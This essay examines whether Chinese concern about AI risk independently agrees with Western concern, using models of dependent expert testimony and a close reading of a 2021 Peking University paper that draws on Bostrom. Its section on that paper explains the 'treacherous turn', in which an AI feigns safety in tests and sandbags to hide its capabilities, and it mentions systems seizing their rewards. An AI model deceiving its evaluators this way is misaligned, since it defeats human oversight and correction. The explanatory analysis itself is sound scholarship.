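# Chinese and other non-Anglophone concern about AI risk: where it comes from and whether it is independent agreement

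## The question, and when agreement adds evidence

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity, above all by escaping human control. Its best-known literature is in English, and most of its writers work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Here, "Western" means that community and its writings, whatever its members' nationality. Scientists, philosophers and officials in China, Japan, France, Russia and other countries have voiced the same belief. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in the United States and China. They found experts in both countries who worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual tasks a human can), machines that improve themselves ever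 faster, and systems that escape human control.

People who are already concerned about AI risk often cite the agreement between Chinese and American scientists as support. It does support the concern if the two groups reached the same conclusion separately, because each has then in effect checked the other. But if the Chinese scientists took the conclusion from American books, the agreement may be only one opinion held by more people. Judging how much the agreement adds requires some history of where the concern in each country came from, and some theory of how much evidence a borrowed or partly borrowed opinion provides.

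### What the agreement is about

The concern consists of four claims:

1. AGI is feasible, and so perhaps is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every kind of thinking.
2. Such a system may be hard to control. Alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend) could fail, and the outcome could be loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system.
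3. Loss of control could be catastrophic for humanity as a whole.
4. Action is urgent.

People can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. In Wasil and Durgin's collection, the US congressman Don Beyer argues for taking the end of humanity seriously even at odds of one in a thousand, which combines a strong claim about urgency with a very weak claim about catastrophe. In the same collection, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The committee accepts that control may be difficult but takes no position on human survival. A person's views on different claims can also come from different sources. A computer scientist in Beijing may know from laboratory work that machines are becoming more capable and have learned from a translated book that the result could be extinction.

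The word *anquan* (安全) further complicates the comparison because it covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents, and security, meaning protection against attack. Chinese has no everyday pair of words that separates the two. Some translators write "security" throughout because any other choice would mean guessing. The *anquan* requirements in the TC260 document deal with both self-replicating models and content that "violates core Socialist values". An official who says AI must be *anquan* may therefore be worried about a system that resists shutdown, a foreign hacker or a chatbot that criticises the Party. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in the translation may count the official as agreeing with a claim the official never considered.

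The Western version of the four claims has a fairly clear lineage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 that a fast machine could carry out a badly chosen purpose before its makers could step in. His work also influenced the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would start an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, worked from about 2000 on how to give such a machine goals that would stay safe while it rewrote itself. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, drew the arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which soon had a Chinese edition. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, recast them for computer scientists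 in *Human Compatible* (2019). The later writers had read the earlier ones, so even within the West these were not five separate discoveries.

Concern in other countries can have four sources. The most obvious is translation, which here includes reading the English originals. The second is local tradition. A philosopher may reach a warning about superintelligence from Confucian or Buddhist ideas about humanity's place in the world. The third is state priorities, since a government that values social order has its own reasons to want machines it can control, and its diplomats may find the subject useful. The fourth is separate technical reasoning, as when a researcher in computer security or robotics meets the control problem in ordinary work. One person can draw on several of these at once, and the main difficulty is separating them.

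### When a second opinion counts

The standard account of the problem comes from the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who asks in *Experts* (2001) how a layperson should treat experts who disagree, and whether the larger group deserves more trust. He doubts that it does in general, and gives the example of a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing from hearing them.

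Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. What matters is how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Let H be the claim that AI could escape human control. Let X stand for the fact that a Canadian researcher believes H, and Y for the fact that a Chinese researcher believes it too. The two beliefs together have this weight:

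P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The Canadian's belief supplies the fraction in the left-hand brackets after the equals sign. Everything the Chinese researcher adds is in the right-hand brackets. Agreement from China therefore raises the probability of H only if

P(Y | X, H) > P(Y | X, not H)

Given that the Canadian already believes the claim, the Chinese researcher's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

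A blind follower fails this condition because both probabilities equal 1, so the fraction is 1. Goldman points out that someone who follows the Canadian 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Foreign readers of Western work do not accept everything they read, but their selectiveness adds evidence only if they reject false claims more often than true ones.

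In an example from *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019), two students each get logic problems right five times in six. When one gives an answer, an onlooker with no other information should be about 83% confident in it. If the other student, working alone, gives the same answer, confidence should rise to 25/26, or about 96%. If the other student copied, it should stay at 83%. Barnett also describes a copier who checks the answer and has a 50% chance of finding a mistake when there is one. If this student never changes a correct answer, agreement is twice as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, so the odds rise from 5:1 to 10:1 and confidence rises to about 91%. A copier who catches only half of all errors therefore still adds a good part of the evidence that a fully independent thinker would.

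Goldman describes two ways in which a person can meet the condition. One is to reach the belief without relying on the other expert at all, as with two eyewitnesses or two laboratories running separate experiments. The other is to start from the expert's reasons, but then think of objections the expert never considered, test them and find that they fail. Readers of translated AI safety books can only meet the condition in the second way, and it is hard for others to tell whether a particular reader has done so. Barnett suggests asking, as if one did not yet know the outcome, how likely this person was to accept the argument if it was good and how likely if it was bad. Published writing sometimes provides evidence. A Chinese author who accepts Bostrom's worry about control but rejects his account of how a machine would get its goals has shown an ability to reject arguments. An author who summarises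 the whole book with approval may have the same ability but has not shown it.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without information either way, we should treat experts' opinions as independent of one another and simply add them up. Goldman answered that people in the same intellectual field very often get their views, directly or indirectly, from some third person or group. AI researchers in different countries read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so Goldman's view fits them better than Pollock's.

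### Followers who choose, and followers who check

In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady rejects the principle, which many philosophers regard as obvious, that a wholly dependent opinion adds no evidence. He agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but defends the practice in a qualified form. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute by Alves and Posselt, explains his objection through weather forecasts. Suppose several sensible people believe tomorrow will be cold only because a certain meteorologist said so. They know nothing about weather, but they know the meteorologist's record. Their agreement is then evidence that the meteorologist is good, and so indirectly that tomorrow will be cold.

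Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of the same name, finds Coady's argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for the belief that humans are warming the planet, they are well placed to judge which colleagues to rely on. Alexandra is less persuaded when Coady extends the argument to rumours. Coady expects rumours to become more credible as they spread because each hearer filters out the implausible ones, but a group with shared false beliefs will find false rumours plausible and pass them on. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but the people who repeat them have something at stake and know some of the facts.

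In AI risk, Coady's kind of evidence is real but probably small. A researcher in Tokyo who comes to share Geoffrey Hinton's fears because Hinton won a Turing Award is relying on a credential that everyone can already see. The researcher's agreement would add more evidence if they had worked with Hinton or checked which of his earlier predictions came true.

Jennifer Lackey made a different argument against the principle in 2013. According to Alves and Posselt, she distinguishes a belief that rests completely on one source from a belief that rests on it in part. In their example, which could describe Bostrom's readers, two specialists working separately reach the same conclusion from a new book in their field. A layperson who hears both has more reason to accept the conclusion than one who hears only one of them, because each specialist brought their own expertise to the reading. Lackey also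 distinguishes followers who monitor a source for errors from followers who merely parrot it. In her view, the agreement of those who parrot a source carries no weight because they are irrational, and no special principle about dependence is needed to explain that.

Barnett replies that such a principle is still necessary, and gives a deliberately odd example. People can tell a chick's sex with 90% reliability either from how it moves its head or from how it struts. One person uses the head method and says "female"; millions use the strut method and say "male". Everyone is rational, nobody copied anyone, and the millions may even have discovered their method separately. But an onlooker who knows that nobody ever misapplies either method should be undecided. The millions of answers should count as only one, because anyone could have predicted that they would all be the same. Barnett therefore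 defines an opinion as completely dependent on another if someone who knew the other could have been certain of it in advance.

Separate discovery of an argument doesn't settle whether it is correct. Suppose that a Russian engineer in the 1960s and an American in the 2000s each worked out, without contact, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. If that argument has a flaw, both of them have accepted a flawed argument. People can make mistakes in philosophical reasoning, so the second discovery makes it less likely that the first was a blunder, but it does little to show that the premises are true.

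Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. He distinguishes two senses of independence, deciding for oneself and approaching a problem from a different perspective. Ten identical experts who each decide for themselves, he writes, are like one piece of evidence checked ten times. Experts with different skills and knowledge have more ways to find flaws in a hypothesis, so they are less likely to accept it by mistake. Wright also finds an error in a formal proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. The proof assumes that a more dependent group is no more likely than a more autonomous one to agree on a truth. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so this assumption means that all their extra agreement is on falsehoods, which presupposes the conclusion. Probabilities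 alone do not show that independent people are more reliable, so someone has to explain what they can notice that the others missed.

These philosophers disagree less on the practical question than their arguments suggest. On all their accounts, someone who only repeats another person's view adds no evidence, but a follower who can detect a bad argument adds some. They differ over whether that follower is a dependent thinker whose opinion still counts, as Lackey has it, or a partly independent one, as Goldman and Barnett would say.

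### Counting experts whose errors go together

Statisticians have put a number on the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, model experts as people who estimate some quantity with errors, and show that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number. Suppose n experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. (A correlation of 0 means that one person's error gives no hint of the other's; 1 means that the errors rise and fall in perfect step.) If each error has variance σ², the average of the n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of k independent estimates would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives

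effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For values of ρ in between, it approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so if errors correlate at 0.5, no number of experts is worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler sum this up by saying that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly.

The correlation here, ρ, is between experts' errors, and it is easy to confuse with a correlation between their opinions. Good experts agree a great deal because they are often right. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. So a survey in which Chinese and American researchers give similar answers does not by itself show that they tend to be wrong together, which is what a high ρ means.

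For two countries the formula needs two correlations. Let ρw be the correlation of errors between two experts within one country, and ρb the correlation between an expert in one country and an expert in the other. With n experts in each, all equally accurate,

effective number = 2n / (1 + (n − 1)ρw + nρb)

Take ten experts per country and ρw = 0.5.

| Group | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Ten Western experts | 1.82 |
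| Twenty Western experts | 1.90 |
| Ten Western and ten foreign, ρb = 0.4 | 2.11 |
| Ten Western and ten foreign, ρb = 0.1 | 3.08 |
| Ten Western and ten foreign, ρb = 0 | 3.64 |

Ten more Western experts add almost no evidence. Ten foreign experts who have read mostly Western work (ρb = 0.4) add about 0.3 of an independent opinion, and ten who have mostly worked independently (ρb = 0.1) add about 1.26. With the best weighting, a single foreign expert at ρb = 0.1 raises the total from 1.82 to 2.50, more than half the gain from all ten. So one well-documented case of separate reasoning is stronger evidence than a long list of signatures.

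Nobody can measure these correlations for AI risk, because identifying an error requires knowing the truth. The formula also assumes numerical estimates of equal accuracy, but most statements about AI risk give no number. The figures in the table therefore illustrate how the quantities behave and are not measurements. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes the same gap in a long debate over whether majority opinion among philosophers counts as evidence, where neither side had estimated how much dependence weakens that evidence.

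In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish several reasons people's errors can be correlated. People may use the same evidence, confer, or share a background such as the same training. These can produce the same correlation but need different treatment. In one of the paper's examples, two friends predict a storm from weather reports that are right 80% of the time. The first friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's raises it to 82% if the two saw different reports, but only to 76% if they saw the same one. The second prediction still helps in that case because either friend might have garbled the report, so their agreement makes it more likely that the report predicted a storm. Translated books don't offer even that gain, because anyone can open *Superintelligence* and see what Bostrom wrote. A Chinese reader's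 report of the book is therefore useful only for the reader's own judgment.

Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, argues that a majority of equally competent experts can fail to settle a question when they all rely on one source, even a good one. His running example is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Inflammation can also raise PSA levels, and when it does, every doctor who relies on the test may make the same mistake, however carefully they interpret the result.

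The political theorists Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann applied this thought in 2013 to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem says that if each member of a group is more likely right than wrong and the members judge independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann observed that even people who never speak to one another can be influenced by the same things, such as a misleading fact or a fashionable theory. They proposed holding all these common causes fixed. It is then plausible that the members judge independently, but not that each is more likely right than wrong on every question, because the common causes sometimes mislead most people. As the group grows, its chance of being right therefore approaches only the probability that the question is not one of these misleading ones. If the available arguments about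 AI risk mislead people in general, adding countries does not help unless some of them have other arguments.

Dependence occasionally makes agreement stronger evidence. Barnett imagines two reliable people who look for chances to disagree with each other, so much that they are never both wrong. When they do agree, they are certainly right. A milder version could apply to scientists in rival states. If a Chinese researcher has professional reasons to dismiss American ideas and accepts one anyway, the acceptance is more surprising and is stronger evidence. This depends on the researcher's actual incentives, since one who needs American co-authors has reasons to agree.

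In a real community, it isn't possible to calculate fully how much evidence agreement adds. Pilditch and colleagues show that the usual Bayesian tools fail even in small networks, once a person passes on a conclusion drawn from other people who may or may not have conferred. The tools then cannot work out how much that person's word should count, so the analyst has to enter the answer by hand. Judgments about whether concern about AI risk in other countries is independent therefore have to rest on the history of each case.

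### Galton's problem, and how to examine a case

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. In a paper printed in 1889, Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of some 350 peoples and looked for customs that tended to occur together, counting each people as a separate case. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting where Tylor presented the paper, asked how many of the cases were really separate, since some peoples might have borrowed their customs from one another or from a common source. This became known as Galton's problem. Later researchers dealt with it partly by choosing societies far apart in place and language. That remedy works poorly for views on AI, because a paper posted in California can be read in Beijing the same day. Borrowing still carries some information, since societies reject many of the customs they encounter. A society that borrows selectively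 is like Lackey's follower who checks.

Six tests help to judge whether a thinker or institution became concerned about AI risk independently. The first is date, meaning what they wrote before any contact with Western AI safety work. An early text is the best evidence of independence, though Wiener's books and a good deal of science fiction were circulating long before Bostrom and could have influenced it. A late text is weaker evidence of Western influence than it seems, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave researchers everywhere new evidence at the same time, and many changed their minds because of it. Their agreement has a common source, but that source is an event rather than a Western author.

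Shared vocabulary and citations are good evidence of contact but weaker evidence about where a belief started, because a scholar may adopt the standard terms for an older thought. Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University who write that the default result of an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic. "Intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase, and a chapter of Bostrom's book is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" Vocabulary also affects which opinions outsiders find. Wasil and Durgin searched with the Chinese terms for AGI, existential risk and alignment, and say that their search was neither systematic nor an attempt to describe the debate over how likely the risks are. Such a search will tend to find people who already use the Western vocabulary. It will miss anyone who expresses the worry in other words, and it does not count those who disagree.

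Researchers who never cite each other can still share biases through their training and funding. Students absorb their supervisors' assumptions, and grants can give researchers an interest in what they find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He adds that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to improve its chances of funding, and that outsiders have trouble detecting this. An AI safety researcher paid to study a danger has an interest in concluding that it is real, and a company researcher has an interest in denying it. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one have the same donor, the same bias may affect both.

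Wright's argument implies that we should look for agreement reached from different premises. Someone who accepts the four claims because a machine with goals will resist shutdown adds little evidence beyond Yudkowsky and Russell's. Agreement adds more when it comes from someone who distrusts goal-based arguments but predicts loss of control from the mathematics of complex systems or a theory of political authority, because that person could have been right where Western writers were wrong. The new premises must still be plausible. A tradition that expects disaster from every powerful new technology would have predicted disaster from AI whether or not AI is dangerous, so it fails Goldman's condition, as the guru's followers do.

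For people who came to the subject through Western books, the most important test is whether they have produced new evidence. If a Chinese team learns about deceptive models from an American paper and then finds deception in its own model, the result is new evidence even though the idea was borrowed, because the team might have found no deception. The result supports the claim that AI may be hard to control, but it gives much less support to the claim that loss of control would be catastrophic.

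The last test is whether people are free to disagree. If a scientist would lose their job for contradicting official policy, they are equally likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement isn't evidence for it. The same applies to a young researcher in California whose colleagues would think it foolish to doubt AI risk. Silence may not indicate agreement either, since people who disagree with a government or funder may never say so in public. Agreement is strongest as evidence when others in the same position have openly disagreed and kept their jobs.

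## Western AI safety books and essays in China

The main Western arguments about AI risk have been available in Chinese since early 2015, when CITIC Press, a large state-owned publisher in Beijing, released a translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Translations of *Life 3.0* by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Russell's *Human Compatible*, and *The Alignment Problem* by the American science writer Brian Christian followed.

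| Book | English original | Chinese edition | Chinese publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 2015, as 超级智能 | CITIC Press |
| *Life 3.0* | 2017 | 2018, as 生命3.0 | Zhejiang Education Publishing House |
| *Human Compatible* | 2019 | 2020, as AI新生 ("AI's new life") | CITIC Press |
| *The Alignment Problem* | 2020 | 2023, as 人机对齐 ("human–machine alignment") | Hunan Science and Technology Press |

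Bill Gates gave the first of these early publicity when he recommended it in March 2015 at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. He was speaking on stage with Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu.

Chinese computer scientists read English for their work, so they could read these books before CITIC published translations. The translations probably mattered more to officials, journalists and philosophers. A Chinese text on superintelligence written after 2015 may owe something to Bostrom even if it does not cite him. Readers could also learn the argument second-hand. For example, an AI ethics website at the University of Science and Technology of China reproduces, in English, the physicist Stephen Hawking's chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* In it Hawking retells I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines and warns that a very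 capable AI whose goals differ from ours could harm us without malice.

Translation sometimes changed the message. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The Chinese version, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Chinese* (2017), came out in May 2017, by which time more than 8,000 people had signed the letter. Its translator rendered "robust" in the title as 强大 (*qiangda*), which means "powerful", although Chinese engineers have a word for "robust", 鲁棒, which imitates the sound of the English. The closing paragraph also uses 强大, so the Chinese text endorses research on making AI systems powerful and beneficial, a goal that a company racing to build AGI could easily support.

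The translation of a later paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Bostrom (2018), had a similar but milder problem. In the Chinese title, *弱势世界假设*, the translator, Xiaohu Zhu, translated "vulnerable" as 弱势, the word Chinese speakers use for disadvantaged social groups, but part of the foreword uses 脆弱, "fragile", instead.

Effective altruists had foreseen this kind of problem. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of Western AI safety research. In 2018 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, advised against rushing to translate its ideas into other languages, because a bad first version is hard to replace. The advice does not seem to have slowed the books. *Life 3.0* appeared in Chinese that year, and *Human Compatible* took only about a year to appear. *The Alignment Problem* took almost three, but commercial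 publishers made the decision, and they had no reason to follow a charity's advice. Todd may have had more influence over the movement's own essays and forum posts, since few people outside it would have translated those.

### A paper from Peking University

In June 2021 seven computer scientists at Peking University published one of the first long Chinese discussions of AGI risk. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes where the danger might come from, how to assess it and how to respond. The seven included Gao Wen, one of China's most senior computer scientists, and Huang Tiejun. Huang then led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit laboratory that built some of the country's first large language models. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, funded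 the work through a project on keeping the new generation of AI secure and under China's own control, and published the paper in its journal.

The Chinese title uses the term strong AI (强人工智能), which the seven treat as equivalent to AGI. They think of it as having consciousness, values and perhaps biological instincts, and describe one possible form as a "machine with a soul". They also write that Chinese researchers and companies had given little attention to AGI safety and had fallen behind work abroad.

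Most of what *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) says about losing control comes from Bostrom. Of the 23 entries in its reference list, 14 are by Chinese authors or institutions, but it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* five times, more than any other entry. The journal's English page lists the book as Oxford University Press, 2015. This is the English edition with the wrong year, since the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014) dates the hardback to July 2014. CITIC's Chinese translation did come out in 2015, so the authors may have read the book in Chinese and cited the original.

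They first cite it for the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's explanation of why testing an AI in a closed environment may not show that it is safe. A system with harmful goals could work out that the best way to achieve them is to behave well until its makers release it, and it would then behave as well in the test as a safe system. It might even fail some tests deliberately to hide its capabilities. It would act on its real goals only when people were too weak to stop it.

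Liu and colleagues at Peking University keep Bostrom's term, translated as 背叛转折 ("turn to betrayal"), but leave out most of his reasoning. They say a weak AI is nothing to worry about, but once AI surpasses people in every ability and has consciousness like theirs, it is hard to judge whether it will go on obeying. Bostrom's argument requires only a system that has goals and can plan, whether or not it is conscious. Liu and colleagues do later reach his practical conclusion that watching such a system in early tests does not show how reliable it will be later. They do so in a paragraph that compares humanity to an employer and AGI to an employee with plans of its own. They give no source for the paragraph, but Bostrom's chapter on control opens with a section called "Two agency problems", and "agency problems" is economists' term for the difficulties of getting an employee to act in an employer's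 interest.

The second borrowing is a list. If people cannot limit what a superintelligence is able to do, they can try to choose what it wants, and Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6*, explains the four methods in the book:

- Direct specification means writing the goals or rules into the system.
- Domesticity means giving it such modest goals that it has little wish to interfere with the world.
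- Indirect normativity means giving it a procedure for working out the right standards by itself.
- Augmentation means starting with a mind that already has acceptable motives and making it more intelligent.

Liu and colleagues list the same four. They divide direct specification into rules and desired consequences, and illustrate the rules with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's summary, confirms that both the division and the example are in the original chapter. They also ask why Asimov's first law should protect humans but not animals or "digital minds". Few engineers worried about the welfare of digital minds in 2021, but Bostrom has a section on it titled "Mind crime". Their word for domesticity, 驯化, means taming an animal, which suggests that the system once had greater ambitions. Their explanation, that the system limits itself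 because its makers have shaped its ambitions, is closer to the original. Danaher, writing in English, also changes the word, to "domestication".

Liu and colleagues share an example with Bostrom that is too odd to be a coincidence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. When the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Liu and colleagues also describe an AI with the goal of keeping people smiling, and point out that making people happy is very different from stimulating their muscles. They conclude that computer code must describe goals precisely, but they omit the second half of Bostrom's story, in which the programmers make the goal more precise and the AI finds another loophole.

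*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the views of three prominent researchers, describes the paper as meandering and its passage on giving AI human values as a puzzling ramble. The passage describes evolutionary algorithms (programs that generate many candidates and keep the best) as a feasible route to human values, and brings up reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewards. It then abruptly states that reproducing the way humans acquire values would be extremely difficult and could work only in whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain.

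The contents page of *Superintelligence* helps explain the sequence. Its chapter on acquiring values covers evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning and the gradual accretion of values, in that order, and emulation later. The Peking University paper appears to condense the chapter into two paragraphs and omit its judgments. Bostrom thought that evolution and reinforcement learning were poor ways to give a superintelligence good values, because a powerful search may satisfy the letter of a test but not its intent, and a system trained on rewards may learn to seize control of them. The paper then cites him for the three steps of emulation: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model as a simulation.

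They end by warning that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, 默认后果必然是造成确定性灾难 ("the default result is necessarily certain catastrophe"). Bostrom more cautiously called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". "Existential" describes how bad the catastrophe would be, whereas the Chinese adjective, 确定性 ("certain"), describes how sure it is to happen.

Bostrom also had an argument for it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from the German university KIT, gives the argument three main premises: the first superintelligence could bring the earth's resources under its control, its intelligence would not determine its goals, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and remove threats. Liu and colleagues have something like the first premise, since they expect a self-improving AGI to go far beyond human understanding,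 but they do not explain why it would do anything harmful. They propose a "controlled intelligence explosion" with the right initial conditions. The publisher's summary of *Superintelligence* uses similar phrases, "engineer initial conditions" and "controlled detonation".

Other parts of the paper come from the authors' own fields. Huang has long worked on neurocomputers, which imitate the structure of the brain and send signals as short spikes. They name neurocomputers as a possible basis for AGI, but note that nobody knows whether certain patterns of noise in the spikes could change a neurocomputer's conclusions. They also use trusted computing, a computer security technique that checks whether a machine behaves as people expect. They compare it to an immune system, and want it to monitor an AGI's actions over time and interrupt any that violate the values the AGI is supposed to have. They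 also want explicit rules for each separate action, and common standards for model design, training methods, datasets and security.

None of this is in Bostrom, and some of it supports the claim that AI may be hard to control. The authors observe that a doctor cannot fully trust a diagnosis without knowing which facts about the patient produced it. But their own examples are about faults and attacks, which are the ordinary concerns of *anquan*. One example is a European rocket that failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could hold. They depend on Bostrom for the idea of a machine that turns on its makers.

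The paper would still be useful evidence if its authors had tested his argument and found that it held, but there's little sign that they did. They raise no objection to it, and where they depart from him, they give no reasons and seem not to have noticed. They also contradict themselves, naming autonomous consciousness (自主意识) as one of three sources of danger and later recommending research to help AGI develop it. They resemble the logic student in Barnett's example who copies the answer more than the one who copies and then checks it. However, they were writing a short survey for a policy journal, to bring a neglected subject to the attention of Chinese engineers.

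### Huang Tiejun's hopes and fears

Huang had written about the same subject in a very different mood six years earlier, in an article titled "Can humans build a 'super brain'?", which *China Reading Weekly* printed on 7 January 2015. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental obstacle to reproducing the human brain physically or in software. He added that machines have faster parts than brains, can work without rest, can cooperate in any number and can improve themselves. He predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

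He looked forward to it because he thought a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and would let humanity escape its physical limits and join a grander course of evolution. He admitted that this might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether "angels or devils" were coming.

The article appeared half a year after the English edition of *Superintelligence* and at about the same time as the Chinese one. Huang may already have heard of the book, but he based his view that superintelligence was feasible on brain research. There is a good case that he reached this view, the first of the four claims that make up AI risk concern, on his own, but not that he did the same for catastrophe. He was hopeful in 2015 about what would follow superintelligence, but by 2021 he had co-authored a paper that called disaster the default, in language taken from Bostrom. That paper cites his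 hopeful article for its point about emulation. Huang might have changed his mind for other reasons, since AI had improved a great deal in those six years, or one of his six co-authors might have written the alarming sentences.

His later statements fit neither text neatly. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In an interview in mid-2025 he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which had not yet come out. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds this implausible. In the same interview he argued that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He has also called for investment in dealing with the risks to match the enthusiasm for development, but BAAI has not become a major producer of safety research.

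Huang separates risks that arrive suddenly, like the atomic bomb, from those that build up unnoticed, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He puts the flood of low-quality machine-written text in the second group. He has also described AGI as a future guardian of civilisation that would expand into space while people watched over the earth. He does not blindly follow any book, so his signature on the 2023 letter is some evidence of independent concern. But his later statements are closer to his optimism of 2015 than to the belief that catastrophe is certain by default.

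Some Chinese writing from these years used a different vocabulary. Ten months before the Peking University paper, Wang (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of natural science, called in *人工智能风险研究* for AI risk to become a specialist field of research. Wang treated strong AI as a major future danger and argued that ethical guidelines and company self-regulation would probably fail to contain it. One of the article's keywords is 致毁知识 ("knowledge that causes ruin"), a Chinese term for dangerous discoveries in any science. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had also begun to write about superintelligence, from his own premises.

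Chinese scholars who start from Western proposals now sometimes sort and criticise them. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reviews four scientific responses to the danger. One is "scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it, which Yang says is often considered too idealistic. The English abstract attributes this plan to "Joshua", evidently because the first name of its author, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, was rendered into Chinese and then back into English.

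### Four essays and their Chinese summaries

The books took months or years to reach China, but essays now take about a day. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. The next day AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, posted a summary. It called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he supports American controls on chip exports to China and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

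The example comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff 2026), for which Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on leave, collected mainland Chinese coverage of four essays that all predict superintelligence within a few years. One of the four is Amodei's. "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discusses how rival states might deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of a race between the United States and China.

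Duff found 61 sources. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay had more than 20 each, Aschenbrenner's had 13, and "Superintelligence Strategy" had six. Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more than 100,000. He estimates that over a million people read about "AI 2027", over a million read about Amodei's essay, and hundreds of thousands read about each of the other two. Discussions of Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, had nearly 280,000 views. State-affiliated bodies took little part in the discussion. The Paper, a state-owned news outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

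The writers took a position on what they were summarising in only about nine of the 61 sources. Duff reads the neutrality of the other 85% as sympathetic engagement, and concludes that Chinese commentators take the essays seriously on their merits. This is weak evidence of Chinese agreement, because a journalist who summarises a foreign essay without comment has not endorsed it, and would probably have summarised a bad essay in the same neutral tone. Duff also does not describe how he searched or what he excluded. His numbers are good evidence that the essays reached a large audience, but they don't measure how many Chinese outlets ignored the essays, because he looked only for coverage of them.

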